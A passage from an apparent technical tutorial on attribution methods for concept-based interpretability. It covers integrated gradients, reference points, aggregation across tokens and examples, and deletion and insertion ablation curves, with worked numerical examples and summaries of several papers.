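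A divergence, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of all the answers are from those the model gives on the actual input. A concept that moves probability from "is" to "who" changes the divergence but not the log-probability of "are". However, the sign of a score no longer shows which answer the concept makes more likely, only whether the concept brings the model closer to its actual output. The divergence is also at its minimum at the actual input, where its gradient is zero, so gradient times coefficient would give every concept a score of zero. Integrated gradients still works because it also uses the gradients along the rest of the path.

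Two rankings for different outputs can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods explain the same output before treating a disagreement between them as real.

### The reference point

Suppose a concept's coefficient averages 5 over a dataset and is 5.2 on the current input. Its weight is 1, so the output rises by 1 for each unit of the coefficient. Starting from zero, the concept scores 5.2, which is how much the output gains from the concept being present at all. Starting from the mean, it scores 0.2, which is how much the output gains from the concept being slightly stronger than usual. Both scores are correct for their reference points. The reference point can also be a counterfactual prompt, such as the same sentence with a singular subject. If the coefficient is 1 on that prompt, the concept scores 4.2, which is its contribution to the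 difference in output between the two prompts.

Zero is a natural reference point for sparse autoencoder features, because most of them are zero on any given input. A feature that is 5 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.05, so its score is nearly the same whether the reference point is zero or the mean. For a concept that is always active, however, zero may be a value that the model never produces.

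Starting from zero can also remove the advantage of integrated gradients over plain gradients. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of gradient methods, notes that the scores equal input times gradient if the model's output grows in proportion to its input. A ReLU network without constant terms is such a model. Halving its input halves its output without changing the gradient, so the average gradient along the path equals the gradient at the input.

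The last layer of a language model such as Llama 3.1 has a related problem. Before computing the logits, the model divides the activation by its overall size, a step called RMSNorm, so shrinking the activation towards zero hardly changes the logits until it is very close to zero. With an ordinary number of steps, the sum misses the part of the path where they do change. The completeness check then fails, and the method ranks the concepts in the same order as gradient times coefficient. Starting from the mean usually avoids the problem, because the activation then changes direction as well as size along the path.

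The mean depends on the dataset. In general text, the concept "a verb comes next" might have a mean of 0.2, and it would score high on "The parents". If the experimenter averages only over prompts that stop just before a verb, the concept's mean is close to its value on "The parents", so it scores close to zero. A ranking based on this second mean leaves out whatever all the prompts in the task share.

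A counterfactual prompt removes shared concepts more precisely, and the model actually produces the activations at both ends of the path. But every prompt needs a suitable partner. Arora and colleagues point out that real text doesn't come in such pairs, and that for many interesting behaviours researchers have no hypothesis from which to construct them. In that setting they use zero as the reference point.

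It helps if the reference point is the value that the ablation will substitute for the coefficient. In the example, a ranking that uses zero as the reference point might put the concept with a score of 5.2 at the top, even though replacing its coefficient with the mean would change the output by only 0.2.

### The blind spot

A concept that equals its reference value scores zero, however much the output depends on it. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) describes this problem in photographs of the retina, where a black reference image gives dark lesions no importance because their pixels are already close to black. Sundararajan and colleagues had used a black image as the reference point for a network that grades diabetic eye disease. The rims of the lesions scored positive and the interiors negative, and they concluded that the network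 focuses on the boundary. Any pixels close to black would have scored near zero, whatever their role.

The choice of reference point affects which concepts the ranking hides. Starting from the mean hides concepts that are always present at about the same strength, starting from a counterfactual prompt hides concepts that both prompts share, and starting from zero hides concepts whose absence matters. De Santis and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs with letter tags, T for taxis, C for cucumbers and Z for zebras. The classifier never reliably learned the Z, and instead recognized zebras by the absence of a T or a C. On a photograph of a zebra, the coefficients of T and C would be zero, so both concepts would score zero from a reference point of zero. Starting from the mean would give them nonzero scores. For example, if T has a mean of 0.3 and lowers the zebra logit by 4 per unit,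 its absence scores (0 − 0.3) × (−4) = 1.2.

Averaging the scores over many reference points, a method called expected gradients, doesn't necessarily solve this. Suppose the concept at 5.2 is at 0 in half of the reference examples and at 10 in the other half. With a constant weight of 1, it scores 5.2 against the first half and −4.8 against the second. These average to 0.2, the same score it gets when the mean is the reference point. A more direct check is to compute the scores from two different reference points and compare the rankings.

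### How much the reference point matters

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference point that carries no signal and gives an output near zero. A near-zero output is not enough by itself, because an imperceptibly altered photograph of a microscope could give a score of zero for "elephant", and attributions measured from it would partly reflect the altered photograph. For text, they use all-zero word vectors. No real text corresponds to these, but they argue that the choice works because training tends to give unimportant words small vectors.

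Several reference points can meet both conditions and still give different results. Most of the evidence concerns input features rather than internal concepts. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* (2025) reports that using black, white, blurred and random images as reference points often yields inconsistent explanations. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) attributes the problem to the path from the reference point to the input. In its experiments on artificial data, a well-chosen reference point gave only positive scores for a sample. When the reference point was badly chosen, other segments of the boundary between the classes influenced the gradients along the path and corrupted the scores.

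Schrouff and colleagues tested reference points with concepts, including black, white, noisy, average and median images. Their method outperformed the original concept scores across several reference points, and a black image and a white image gave consistent results on ImageNet photographs. They still expect the best reference point to differ between applications.

One of their reference points has an odd consequence. It is the activation at which the model is maximally undecided, and for the last layer of a two-class classifier Schrouff and colleagues derive the formula

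score = cos²(θ) × (p − 0.5)

where θ is the angle between the concept vector and the output weights, and p is the predicted probability. Only p depends on the input, and it is the same for every concept. Ranked by the size of their scores, the concepts come out in the same order for every input, including inputs from which the top concept is missing.

In Sarpong and Commey's view, dependence on the reference point becomes a failure if researchers do not state which reference point they used, or if they present the result as the only correct attribution, but it is not a failure in itself.

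### Interpolating a layer or the input

The next choice is between a layer path and an input path. A layer path changes the activation at one layer directly, while an input path changes the model's input, which in turn changes the activation, as in conductance.

An input path changes all the layers together, whereas on a layer path the model keeps running on the actual input, and whatever bypasses the chosen activation stays fixed. If the concepts belong to one MLP block, the residual stream still carries the output of earlier layers past the block unchanged, so the scores add up to the effect of changing that block alone. Each layer has its own total, and adding scores from several layers can count the same information more than once.

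The input path needs less compute if the experimenter wants scores for many layers, because each step gives the gradients for all of them in one forward and one backward pass. With ten steps and 30 layers, that takes ten passes in each direction, while separate layer paths take 300 shorter ones. For a single layer, the layer path needs less compute. The layer path also allows more reference points. An input path can't start with every concept at its mean value, because no prompt is likely to produce those values. An input path between two prompts also requires them to be the same length, because the experimenter has to blend their word vectors position by position.

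Arora and colleagues also describe a common shortcut called IG-inputs. It averages the gradient along the input path and then multiplies by the unit's total change, whereas conductance multiplies the gradient by the unit's change at every step. The two agree only if the unit changes at a steady rate or the gradient stays constant. Suppose a unit's value is y = α² and the output is y², which rises from 0 to 1 along the path. Conductance gives the unit a score of 1. The shortcut multiplies the average gradient of 2/3 by the total change of 1, so its score of 2/3 misses a third of the output.

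Even so, the shortcut, IG-inputs, did better than a layer path in results for Llama 3.1 that Arora and colleagues take from the *MIB* benchmark. The score is how far a circuit's faithfulness deviates from 1, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so lower is better. Over five tasks, IG-inputs averaged 0.10, the layer path 0.16 and random selection 0.74. The two methods were level on completing names and on arithmetic, and the gap came from two sets of science questions. Both methods were ranking connections between large components, so the results are only indirect evidence about concepts.

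### Combining scores across tokens

A language model has a separate activation for each token (a word or part of a word), so a concept gets a score at every position in the prompt. Arora and colleagues rank the same neuron at two positions as two items. This works well for sentences built from a template, where the second word is always the subject. In ordinary text the second word could be anything, so a ranking over many examples has to combine the scores from different positions.

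Adding up a concept's scores across tokens preserves completeness, but +3 at one token and −3 at another cancel out. Sums also favour concepts that are active at many tokens. A concept that scores 0.1 at each of 100 tokens totals 10 and outranks one that scores 5 at the single decisive token. Dividing by the number of tokens at which the concept is active would reverse the order. XRAI, an image method that Sarpong and Commey describe, makes a similar correction by dividing a region's summed pixel scores by its area.

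The ablation has to match the ranking. If the scores are sums over positions, the experimenter should remove the concept at every position.

### Signed and absolute scores

A signed ranking runs from the concepts that raise the output most to those that lower it most. An absolute ranking sorts concepts by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign. The signed ranking suits a test that looks for a fall in the output. With the absolute ranking, the top two concepts might score +4 and −4, and removing both could leave the output unchanged. Absolute scores suit a divergence better, because it increases whichever way the probabilities move. Arora and colleagues use both conventions, choosing neurons by highest score and the connections between them by magnitude.

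The choice matters even more when averaging over examples. A concept that scores +2 on half of the examples and −2 on the rest has a signed average of zero, the same as a concept that does nothing. In the bar-orientation network of Schrouff and colleagues, the orientation concept scored about 50 percentage points for vertical bars and −50 for horizontal bars. Its average over equal numbers of each would be about zero, although orientation completely determines the answer.

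A better choice of output can prevent this. Suppose the plural concept is 1 for plural subjects and 0 for singular ones, the output is always the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is", and the concept's weight is 2. With counterfactual prompts as reference points, the concept scores (1 − 0) × 2 = +2 on plural sentences and (0 − 1) × 2 = −2 on singular ones. If the output is instead the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, the weight on singular sentences becomes −2, so the score there is (0 − 1) × (−2) = +2 and the average is +2.

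Otherwise the experimenter can average the absolute scores, which gives the concept a 2. But the absolute averages don't add up to the average change in the output, as the signed averages do. Noise also no longer cancels, so a concept that fluctuates randomly between +0.5 and −0.5 outranks one that scores +0.4 every time. The experimenter can spot such cases by listing both averages for each concept.

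### Combining scores across examples

Averaging only the signs, as the original concept scores do, loses too much information for a ranking. Schrouff and colleagues show this with an image classifier's "basketball" class. The ball, hoop, floor and jersey all got the maximum sign-based score of 1, and perceived race and gender got 0.91 and 0.85. Averaging the integrated scores put the ball first and the hoop second, followed by the floor and the jersey. The scores for race and gender were indistinguishable from those of concept vectors trained on shuffled labels, though Schrouff and colleagues caution that this does not prove the model unbiased.

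Examples with a large change in output dominate a plain average, so an example where the output changes by 20 has far more influence on the ranking than one where it changes by 1. Dividing each example's scores by its total change evens out this influence, but it fails when the total is close to zero. Averaging the concepts' ranks is another option, but it ignores how far apart the scores are.

Any average can also be a poor guide to single cases. Schrouff and colleagues asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether a model would label an image "zebra". Participants without explanations were right 69% of the time, and those who saw only class-wide concept scores were right 65% of the time. Those who also saw the scores for each image were right 82% of the time. Many of the 40 images were borderline cases, which may have made the class-wide scores less helpful.

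### Ranking on one set of examples and testing on another

A ranking for a whole task is meant to apply to examples the experimenter has not scored, so the test should use new examples. Arora and colleagues compute the ranking for each task on 300 pairs of prompts and test it on 40 others.

Among thousands of concepts, some will score high by luck. Suppose 10,000 concepts have no effect on average, but their scores vary from example to example with a standard deviation of 1. Averaged over 300 examples, each score has a standard deviation of about 0.06, and the highest of the 10,000 will typically be around 0.22. Ablating the top concept on the same 300 examples would seem to confirm the ranking, because its high score came from chance variation in those examples, but its expected effect on new examples is zero.

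An experimenter who tries ten combinations of output, reference point and averaging, and reports the one with the best test result, has fitted the ranking to the test examples. *Enhancing Visual Feature Attribution via Weighted Integrated Gradients* builds this kind of selection into its method by giving more weight to reference points that produce more faithful explanations. The experimenter should make such choices using the ranking examples or a third set.

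Testing a ranking on new examples from the same template is a weak test, because it can show that the ranking holds for other nouns and verbs but not for other kinds of sentence. The verb agreement benchmark has four sentence types, so an experimenter could rank concepts on three and test the ranking on the fourth. A ranking for a single input applies only to that input, so it should be tested by ablation on the same input.

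## Building the ablation curve

The deletion curve plots the model's output against the number of top-ranked concepts removed. Under a good ranking the output falls early.

### The procedure

1. Compute the attribution scores and fix the order of the concepts.
2. Run the model on a test example without changing anything and record the output. This is the curve's value at k = 0.
3. Set the coefficient of the top-ranked concept to its ablation value, such as zero. Leave the other coefficients and the error term as they are.
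4. Rebuild the activation from the coefficients, the directions and the error term, put it into the layer, run the rest of the model and record the same output.
5. Remove the next concept too, keep the earlier ones removed, and repeat step 4. Continue until nothing is left. If the error term has a place in the ranking, ablate it when its turn comes.
6. Do this for every test example and average the outputs at each k.
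7. Repeat the procedure with the concepts in random order.

The experimenter does not recompute the scores between removals, because updated scores would test a series of rankings instead of the original one. In the four-concept example, where F = 2·min(1, c1 + c2) + 1.5·c3 + 0.25·c4, the redundant concepts c1 and c2 each score 1. Removing c1 would raise c2's recomputed score to 2, because c2 alone would then produce the first term.

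If the ranking covers several layers, removing an early concept also changes the later concepts that depend on it. Arora and colleagues hold only the ablated items at fixed values and recompute the others.

Each point on the curve takes one forward pass per example and no gradients. With tens of thousands of concepts, measuring every k would still take a lot of compute, so an experimenter might measure only k = 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and so on.

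### Deletion and insertion

The test comes from research on image classifiers. In a 2017 paper, Wojciech Samek and colleagues replaced regions of an image with random pixels, starting with the regions an attribution method had scored highest, and measured how quickly the classifier's output fell. In 2018, Vitali Petsiuk, Abir Das and Kate Saenko introduced two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-scoring pixels first, while insertion starts from an image without its detail and restores them first.

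Fel and colleagues adapted both scores to concepts. C-Deletion sets coefficients to zero one at a time, from most to least important. C-Insertion starts with every coefficient at zero and restores them one at a time. They describe the insertion order as increasing importance, which is the reverse of the usual convention.

The insertion curves below restore the most important concepts first. Restoring the least important first would only reproduce the deletion curve from right to left, with the same area. With four concepts, for example, removing the top three leaves the same set as restoring only the fourth. A good ranking would then give a low area, but Fel and colleagues treat a high C-Insertion score as good, which only makes sense if the most important concepts come first.

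To summarize a curve in one number, the experimenter computes the area under it. If Fₖ is the output at k and there are n concepts,

area = (F₀/2 + F₁ + F₂ + ... + Fₙ₋₁ + Fₙ/2) / n

This formula joins the points with straight lines and rescales the horizontal axis to run from 0 to 1, so the area is the curve's average height. A smaller area is better for deletion, and a larger one is better for insertion. This assumes that the important concepts raise the measured output, which could be a logit, for example. If the output is instead a divergence from the model's original answer, it starts at zero and grows as concepts are removed, so the directions are reversed. Samek and colleagues reported the area above the curve, for which higher is better.

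The area under the curve is not very informative for very large dictionaries. Suppose there are 100,000 concepts, and the output falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 over the first 100 removals under one ranking and over the first 1,000 under another. The areas are 0.0005 and 0.005. Both look excellent compared with the 0.5 that a steady decline over all 100,000 would give, even though the second ranking needs ten times as many concepts as the first. Plotting the number of removals on a logarithmic axis, or reporting how many removals halve the output, shows the difference.

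### The curves for the four-concept example

Integrated gradients ranks the concepts c3, c1, c2, c4, while gradient times coefficient ranks them c3, c4, c1, c2. Each method gives c1 and c2 equal scores, but the two concepts are interchangeable, so breaking the tie the other way would give the same curves. With zero as the ablation value, the outputs are:

| Test | Order | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | Area |
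|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Integrated gradients | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.66 |
| Deletion | Gradient × coefficient | 3.75 | 2.25 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.03 |
| Deletion | Average of random orders | 3.75 | 3.31 | 2.54 | 1.44 | 0 | 2.29 |
| Insertion | Integrated gradients | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 2.59 |
| Insertion | Gradient × coefficient | 0 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 2.22 |
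| Insertion | Average of random orders | 0 | 1.44 | 2.54 | 3.31 | 3.75 | 2.29 |

Integrated gradients has the best area on both tests. Gradient times coefficient beats random order on deletion but does worse than random on insertion, because it restores the nearly irrelevant c4 before c1 or c2. An experimenter who ran only the deletion test would miss this ranking error.

The comparison also depends on k. After two removals, the output is 2 for gradient times coefficient and 2.25 for integrated gradients, so testing only the top two concepts would favour the worse ranking. Removing c1 second has no effect while c2 is still there, and integrated gradients gives the lower output only at the third removal.

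Neither ranking has the most damaging pair, c1 and c2, as its top two. Removing both lowers the output to 1.75. No order can be the most damaging at every k, because the most damaging single concept, c3, is not in that pair. None of the 24 possible orders has a deletion area below the 1.66 of integrated gradients. A ranking can therefore have the lowest possible area even though its top k concepts are not the k that do the most damage when removed together.

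### Why the curve tests only the order

Sarpong and Commey write v(S) for the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and all the others have their reference values. With four concepts there are 16 possible sets, and a deletion curve plots v for five of them, starting with the full set and removing one concept at a time until the set is empty. Changing the order of removal changes which sets come in between, but the curve still starts and ends at the same values.

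If the ablation value equals the reference point, the curve runs from F(h) to F(h′) under every ranking. By completeness, the integrated gradients scores add up to F(h) − F(h′). Subtracting the scores one by one from the starting output gives a predicted curve, which in the example is 3.75, 2.25, 1.25, 0.25, 0. The predicted and measured curves must agree at both ends but can differ in between. At k = 2, for example, the predicted output is 1.25 but the measured output is 2.25.

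The scores affect the measured curve only by setting the order in which concepts are removed. Scores of 3.6 for c3, 0.08 for c1, 0.05 for c2 and 0.02 for c4 also add up to 3.75 and give the same order, so they produce the same curve, even though they badly overstate the importance of c3. The measured curve also doesn't reveal whether the scores satisfy completeness. The scores from gradient times coefficient add up to only 1.75, which predicts an output of 2 after every concept is removed, but the measured output is 0 for any ranking. To test the sizes as well, the experimenter has to compare the predicted curve with the measured one.

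If the reference point and the ablation value differ, the scores no longer add up to the total fall of the curve, and a poor curve may reflect this mismatch instead of an error in the attribution. In their experiments without paired prompts, Arora and colleagues compute scores from a reference point of zero but use mean ablation in the main test. They also report results with zero ablation, which matches the reference point.

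The error term also affects the ends of the curve. If the experimenter removes every concept but keeps the error term, the final output is whatever the error term produces by itself. Fel and colleagues avoid this by leaving the error term out from the start, so their curve begins at the output for the reconstructed activation.

### Circuit faithfulness and circuit completeness

Researchers who study circuits use nearly the same curves but rescale them. Arora and colleagues treat the k highest-scoring components as the circuit C. They compute its faithfulness, (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)), and a second measure:

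circuit completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

The new term, m(M∖C), is the output measure with the circuit ablated and the rest of the model intact. An ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour on its own, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot produce the behaviour without it. Despite the name, low circuit completeness is good. The metric is unrelated to the completeness of attribution scores.

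Circuit faithfulness is an insertion curve when plotted against k, and circuit completeness is a deletion curve. Both are rescaled so that the full model scores 1 and the fully ablated model scores 0. Arora and colleagues used another attribution method, RelP, and came close to the ideal on both measures with about 200 neurons.

In the four-concept example, the top two concepts by integrated gradients are c3 and c1. Their circuit faithfulness is 3.5/3.75 = 0.93, so the pair reproduces nearly all of the output. Their circuit completeness is 2.25/3.75 = 0.60, because c2 can replace c1. If the output were a sum of the concepts' contributions, the two numbers would add up to 1. Here they add up to 1.53, and the excess over 1 indicates that c1 and c2 are redundant.

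Arora and colleagues average the numerator and the denominator over all examples before dividing. Dividing first can distort the result. Suppose ablating everything lowers the measure by 4 on one example and by 0.1 on another, and the circuit recovers 3 and 0.3, respectively. The ratios are 0.75 and 3, and their average of 1.88 suggests that the circuit recovers almost twice the full effect. Averaging before dividing gives 3.3/4.1 = 0.80.

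### Correlating scores with effects

A companion test checks whether the scores predict the effects of removal. The simplest version removes one concept at a time, restoring each before removing the next, and correlates the drops in the output with the scores. Fel and colleagues use C-μFidelity, which removes random sets of concepts and correlates the effect of each removal with the importance the method assigns to the removed concepts. Unlike the deletion curve, an ordinary correlation takes the relative sizes of the scores into account.

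The number of concepts removed together can decide which method wins. For the four-concept example, the correlations between the summed scores and the drops in output are:

| Removed together | Integrated gradients | Gradient × coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One concept | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Two concepts | 0.74 | 0.45 |

Removing c1 or c2 alone has no effect, and gradient times coefficient correctly gives each a score of 0. Integrated gradients gives each a score of 1, which is wrong as a prediction for a single removal. But removing both lowers the output by 2, which is exactly the sum of their integrated gradients scores, while their gradient times coefficient scores sum to 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues saw the same pattern with single filters, where gradient times activation had the higher correlation. Experimenters should therefore report how many concepts they removed each time.

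Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, apply a test of this kind to the image generator FLUX.1. Their features come from transcoders, small networks that learn to predict an MLP block's output from its input using a few active features. They calculate how much earlier features contribute to a chosen target feature in a linearized copy of the model, where attention and normalization stay fixed at their values for the current input. The contributions in this copy add up, apart from small ones that they drop, but Mazur and colleagues point out that this doesn't show that the contributions predict what happens in the original model.

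To find out, they built graphs of these contributions for 86 target features. In each graph, they took the 30 features with the most influence on the others, ablated each one in the original model at a single position in the image or prompt, and measured how the other 29 changed. This gives 870 pairs per graph. On a set of 30 targets, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects averaged 0.658 when they built the graphs with up to 500 backward passes. Tripling the number of passes raised the correlation only to 0.691, while the simplified graphs grew from an average of 317 vertices to 652.

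These correlations show that the predictions are informative but far from exact. They compare only the sizes of the effects, so a prediction with the wrong sign can still count as accurate. The measured effects are changes in other features, not in the final image, and the scores are not integrated gradients. The test also leaves out error terms, which accounted for about 30% of the activation to be explained when the target was an image feature. Mazur and colleagues add that the targets come from their case studies and are not an independent sample.

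They also checked one prediction on finished images. In one of their graphs, a single feature was the dominant source of another feature that responds to reflections in water and mirrors. Multiplying the source feature's activation by −30 removed or noticeably weakened the reflection in 44 of 85 images. The same intervention on two features with about 1% of the source feature's direct contribution left all 85 images unchanged.

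### When integrated gradients is optimal

Fel and colleagues proved that in the last layer before the logits, ranking by integrated gradients gives the best possible deletion and insertion scores. In this layer the logit of a class is a weighted sum of the activations, so it is also linear in the coefficients:

F = b + w1·c1 + w2·c2 + ... + wn·cn

Each weight wᵢ is the dot product of the concept's direction with the class's output weights, and b is a constant. The following proof uses zero as both the reference point and the ablation value.

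1. The gradient of F with respect to cᵢ is wᵢ everywhere, so the integrated gradients score is sᵢ = wᵢcᵢ.
2. Setting a group of coefficients to zero lowers F by exactly the sum of their scores, whichever other concepts are present.
3. Among all groups of k concepts, the k with the highest scores have the largest sum. Any other group contains some concept j from outside the top k and lacks some concept i from the top k. Swapping j for i changes the sum by sᵢ − sⱼ, which is never negative, and repeating such swaps leads to the top k.
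4. Each top-k group contains the one before it, so a single order reaches the lowest possible output at every k. The area under its deletion curve is therefore also the lowest possible.
5. Restoring a group of concepts raises F from b by the sum of their scores, so the same order gives the highest possible insertion curve.

Fel and colleagues prove the result with matroids, mathematical structures where picking the best remaining item at each step gives the best overall choice. The swapping argument is a simpler form of the same idea. It also works for other reference points, with sᵢ = wᵢ(cᵢ − cᵢ′), as long as ablation sets each concept to its reference value cᵢ′.

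Concepts have to be ranked by signed score. Suppose b is 0 and three concepts have scores of 3, 1 and −2. Removing them in that order takes the output from 2 to −1, then −2, then 0. The curve falls below its final value because the last concept lowers the output until it is removed. Ranking by absolute size would put the −2 concept second and give outputs of 2, −1, 1 and 0, so the curve would be higher at k = 2 (1 instead of −2).

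Any method that puts the concepts in the same order does equally well. According to the theorem, these include gradient times coefficient, occlusion (removing each concept separately and measuring the drop) and RISE (averaging the output over random masks). A curve measured in the last layer therefore can't show that integrated gradients is better than any of them. The plain gradient doesn't have this guarantee, because it ranks concepts by wᵢ and ignores how strongly each one is present.

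A second theorem covers C-μFidelity. For the same four methods, the drop in the output equals the sum of the removed scores, so the correlation between the two is exactly 1.

Both theorems concern the logit. A logit difference is linear in the coefficients too, so the argument carries over, but a probability is not.

### Where the proof stops in deeper layers

Nonlinear steps such as ReLUs lie between an earlier layer and the logits, so the effect of removing one concept can depend on which others are present. When it does, the second step of the proof fails. In the four-concept example, removing c1 doesn't change the output if c2 is present, but lowers it by 2 if c2 is absent.

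In that example, the integrated gradients ranking had the best possible deletion area but not the best insertion area. Restoring c1 first raises the output to 2, while restoring c3 first raises it to only 1.5. The order c1, c3, c4, c2 gives outputs of 0, 2, 3.5, 3.75 and 3.75, with an area of 2.78, compared with 2.59 for the integrated gradients order. Integrated gradients ranks c1 too low for insertion because its score of 1 is less than its effect when c2 is absent.

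Deletion can give misleading results when two concepts work only in combination. Take F = 2·c1·c2 + 1.5·c3, with all coefficients at 1. Integrated gradients gives 1 to c1, 1 to c2 and 1.5 to c3. Removing the concepts in the order c3, c1, c2 gives outputs of 3.5, 2, 0 and 0, with an area of 1.25. Removing c1 first eliminates the whole product, so the order c1, c3, c2 gives 3.5, 1.5, 0 and 0, with a smaller area of 1.08.

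A network built from ReLUs is linear within small regions, and the theorem holds for removals that stay inside one region. Setting a strong concept to zero is a large change that will often cross into another region. In language models such as Llama 3.1, normalization before the output weights breaks linearity even for the last activation in the residual stream, so the theorem applies only to concepts read after that step. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on ResNet50, scores on all three tests were better towards the end of the network.

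### A language model with additive concepts

The company Guide Labs built a language model in which the linear formula holds by design. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe this model, Steerling-8B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. Just before the output weights, it splits the activation h into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual

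The known part is a weighted sum of directions for labelled concepts. An automatic annotator tagged the training text with these labels, which come from a library of more than 33,000 concepts. The unknown part is a similar sum over many more directions that have no labels, and the residual is whatever remains. The output weights are linear, so each token's logit is the sum of the contributions from each known concept, each unknown concept and the residual.

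A known concept with coefficient kᵢ and direction Kᵢ contributes kᵢ·(Kᵢ · W) to the logit of a token with output weights W. This contribution is exactly the concept's integrated gradients score when the reference point is zero, and removing the concept lowers the logit by the same amount. Ranking by this contribution is therefore optimal for both curves. Madsen and colleagues call a match between predicted and measured changes "agreement", and an additive design like this one satisfies it without error.

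This exactness is easy to achieve. Steerling-8B computes the residual as h minus the other two parts, so the three parts add up to h whatever the concepts are. Any dictionary with an error term splits the last activation just as exactly. Suppose known concepts contribute 0.1 to a logit of 5, unknown concepts 0.2 and the residual 4.7. Even the best order for removing concepts would lower the logit only to 4.7. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant residual would leave the decomposition exact but "practically vacuous".

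Steerling-8B differs from an ordinary model with a dictionary in how it is trained. Randomly dropping the residual discourages the model from relying on it, and a further objective trains the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the labelled concepts fail to capture. Madsen and colleagues require an interpretable model's concepts to account for a minimum share of the prediction, and the residual to be reported. The known concepts' share needs to be considered separately, because a ranking with unlabelled directions at the top would be faithful but hard to interpret.

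Removing a concept also requires holding the residual fixed. If the software recomputed the residual as h minus the remaining concepts, it would include the removed concept's contribution and the logit would stay the same.

The formula is linear only in the coefficients, and only within a single pass. The coefficients come from small nonlinear networks that take h as input, so the theorem doesn't cover how words in the prompt or activations in earlier layers affect the logits. It also doesn't cover longer outputs, because Steerling-8B fills in a block of tokens over several passes. Once an ablation changes one of these tokens, the later passes start from different text and produce different coefficients. A curve for the probability of a whole sentence can therefore differ from the sum of the scores, even though each logit within a pass matches that sum exactly.

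## Comparing the curve with random removal

A falling deletion curve is weak evidence for a ranking. If 20 concepts each raise a logit by between 0.1 and 0.5, removing them in any order, even alphabetical, lowers the logit at every step. To support the ranking, removing concepts in ranked order has to lower the output faster than removing them in an order that ignores the scores.

In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tested a ranking of concepts for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They describe both the image and the label by the strengths of 4,751 named concepts, such as "brightly colored feathers". A concept's score is its strength in the image multiplied by its strength in the label, and the scores add up to the label's logit. Removing the top concept lowered the logit by 0.03 on average, the top three by 0.08,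 the top five by 0.13 and the top ten by 0.23.

Ozdemir and colleagues take this steady increase to confirm that the concepts are causally involved. But they remove a concept by subtracting its score from the logit, so the drop always equals the sum of the removed scores. If the scores are positive, the drop increases with each removal, whatever the order.

Their comparison with random removal is better evidence. Removing the top ten concepts changed the predicted class for 845 of 5,000 images (16.9%), while removing ten random concepts changed it for 70 (1.4%). They do not say which concepts the random draws could include. If they drew from the whole vocabulary of 4,751 concepts, the control was weak, because an image has on average 490 concepts with scores above 0.01, and ten random draws would include only about one of them.

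### Which concepts the random order may remove

Suppose a sparse autoencoder has 16,000 features, of which 50 are active on the current input. Their contributions to a logit add up to 5. Five features contribute 0.9 each, 20 contribute 0.15 each, and the other 25 lower the logit by 2.5 in total. The effect of removing ten features depends on where they come from:

| Ten features removed | Average fall in the logit |
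|---|---|
| Random, from all 16,000 | 0.003 |
| Random, from the 50 active features | 1 |
| Random, from the 25 that raise the logit | 3 |
| Top ten by contribution | 5.25 |

Suppose the control removes features drawn at random from the whole dictionary of 16,000, of which 50 are active. Ten draws contain 10 × 50/16,000 = 0.03 active features on average, and about 97% of such draws contain none. Setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing, so the control curve stays nearly flat. Even 1,000 removals would include only about three active features. A ranking that listed the 50 active features in random order would lower the logit by 1 on average after ten removals, 320 times as much as the control. Beating this control therefore shows only that the ranking separates active features from inactive ones.

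**Active concepts.** Choosing the random features only from those active on the current input eliminates this advantage. But some active features raise the logit and others lower it, so the effects of removing a random set partly cancel. A ranking that got every sign right but was otherwise random would still outperform random removal by 3 to 1.

A ranking can beat random draws from the features that raise the logit only if it separates large contributions from small ones. If the experimenter uses the attribution scores under test to decide which features raise the logit, any sign errors in those scores carry over to the control. The experimenter can determine the signs independently by removing each active feature separately and recording whether the logit falls, which takes one forward pass per feature.

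**Concepts matched on activation size.** Removing a concept with a large coefficient changes the activation more, which may disturb the network whatever the concept stands for. To control for this, the experimenter compares removing each top-ranked concept with removing a random one that has a similar coefficient. If the concepts' directions differ in length, the experimenter matches the coefficient times the length instead. The largest coefficients may have no close match, as when one concept has a coefficient of 40 and the next largest is 12.

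Ranking the concepts by activation alone means sorting them by coefficient, which requires no random draws or gradients. If integrated gradients does no better than this ranking, there was no need to compute the gradients. Plain activation was easy to beat in the single-filter test by Dhamdhere and colleagues, but this may not be true of other models.

**The reversed order.** Removing the lowest-ranked concepts first checks the whole ranking, but this reversed order is easier to beat than random order, so it cannot replace it. In the four-concept example, the deletion area is 1.66 for integrated gradients, 2.29 for random order and 2.59 for the reversed ranking, so random order lies between the two, as expected. If the concepts' effects were additive, the areas for the ranking and its reverse would average exactly the random area. Here they average 2.13 rather than 2.29 because c1 and c2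 are redundant.

### A control that removes real contributors

The random baseline in *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* consists of positive contributors. The classifier describes an image and a class name by the strengths of the same concepts and multiplies the two strengths of each concept. The sum of the five largest products, after rescaling, is the score for the class. For each image, the experimenters ranked the concepts by contribution and either removed the top k or kept only the top k. They then did the same with k random concepts that also contributed positively. On the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the classifier was right 81.74% of the time with all concepts in place. With the changes, its accuracy in percent was:

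| k | Remove top k | Remove k random | Keep top k | Keep k random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.91 | 74.51 | 47.44 | 18.34 |
| 2 | 31.62 | 62.48 | 70.73 | 36.15 |
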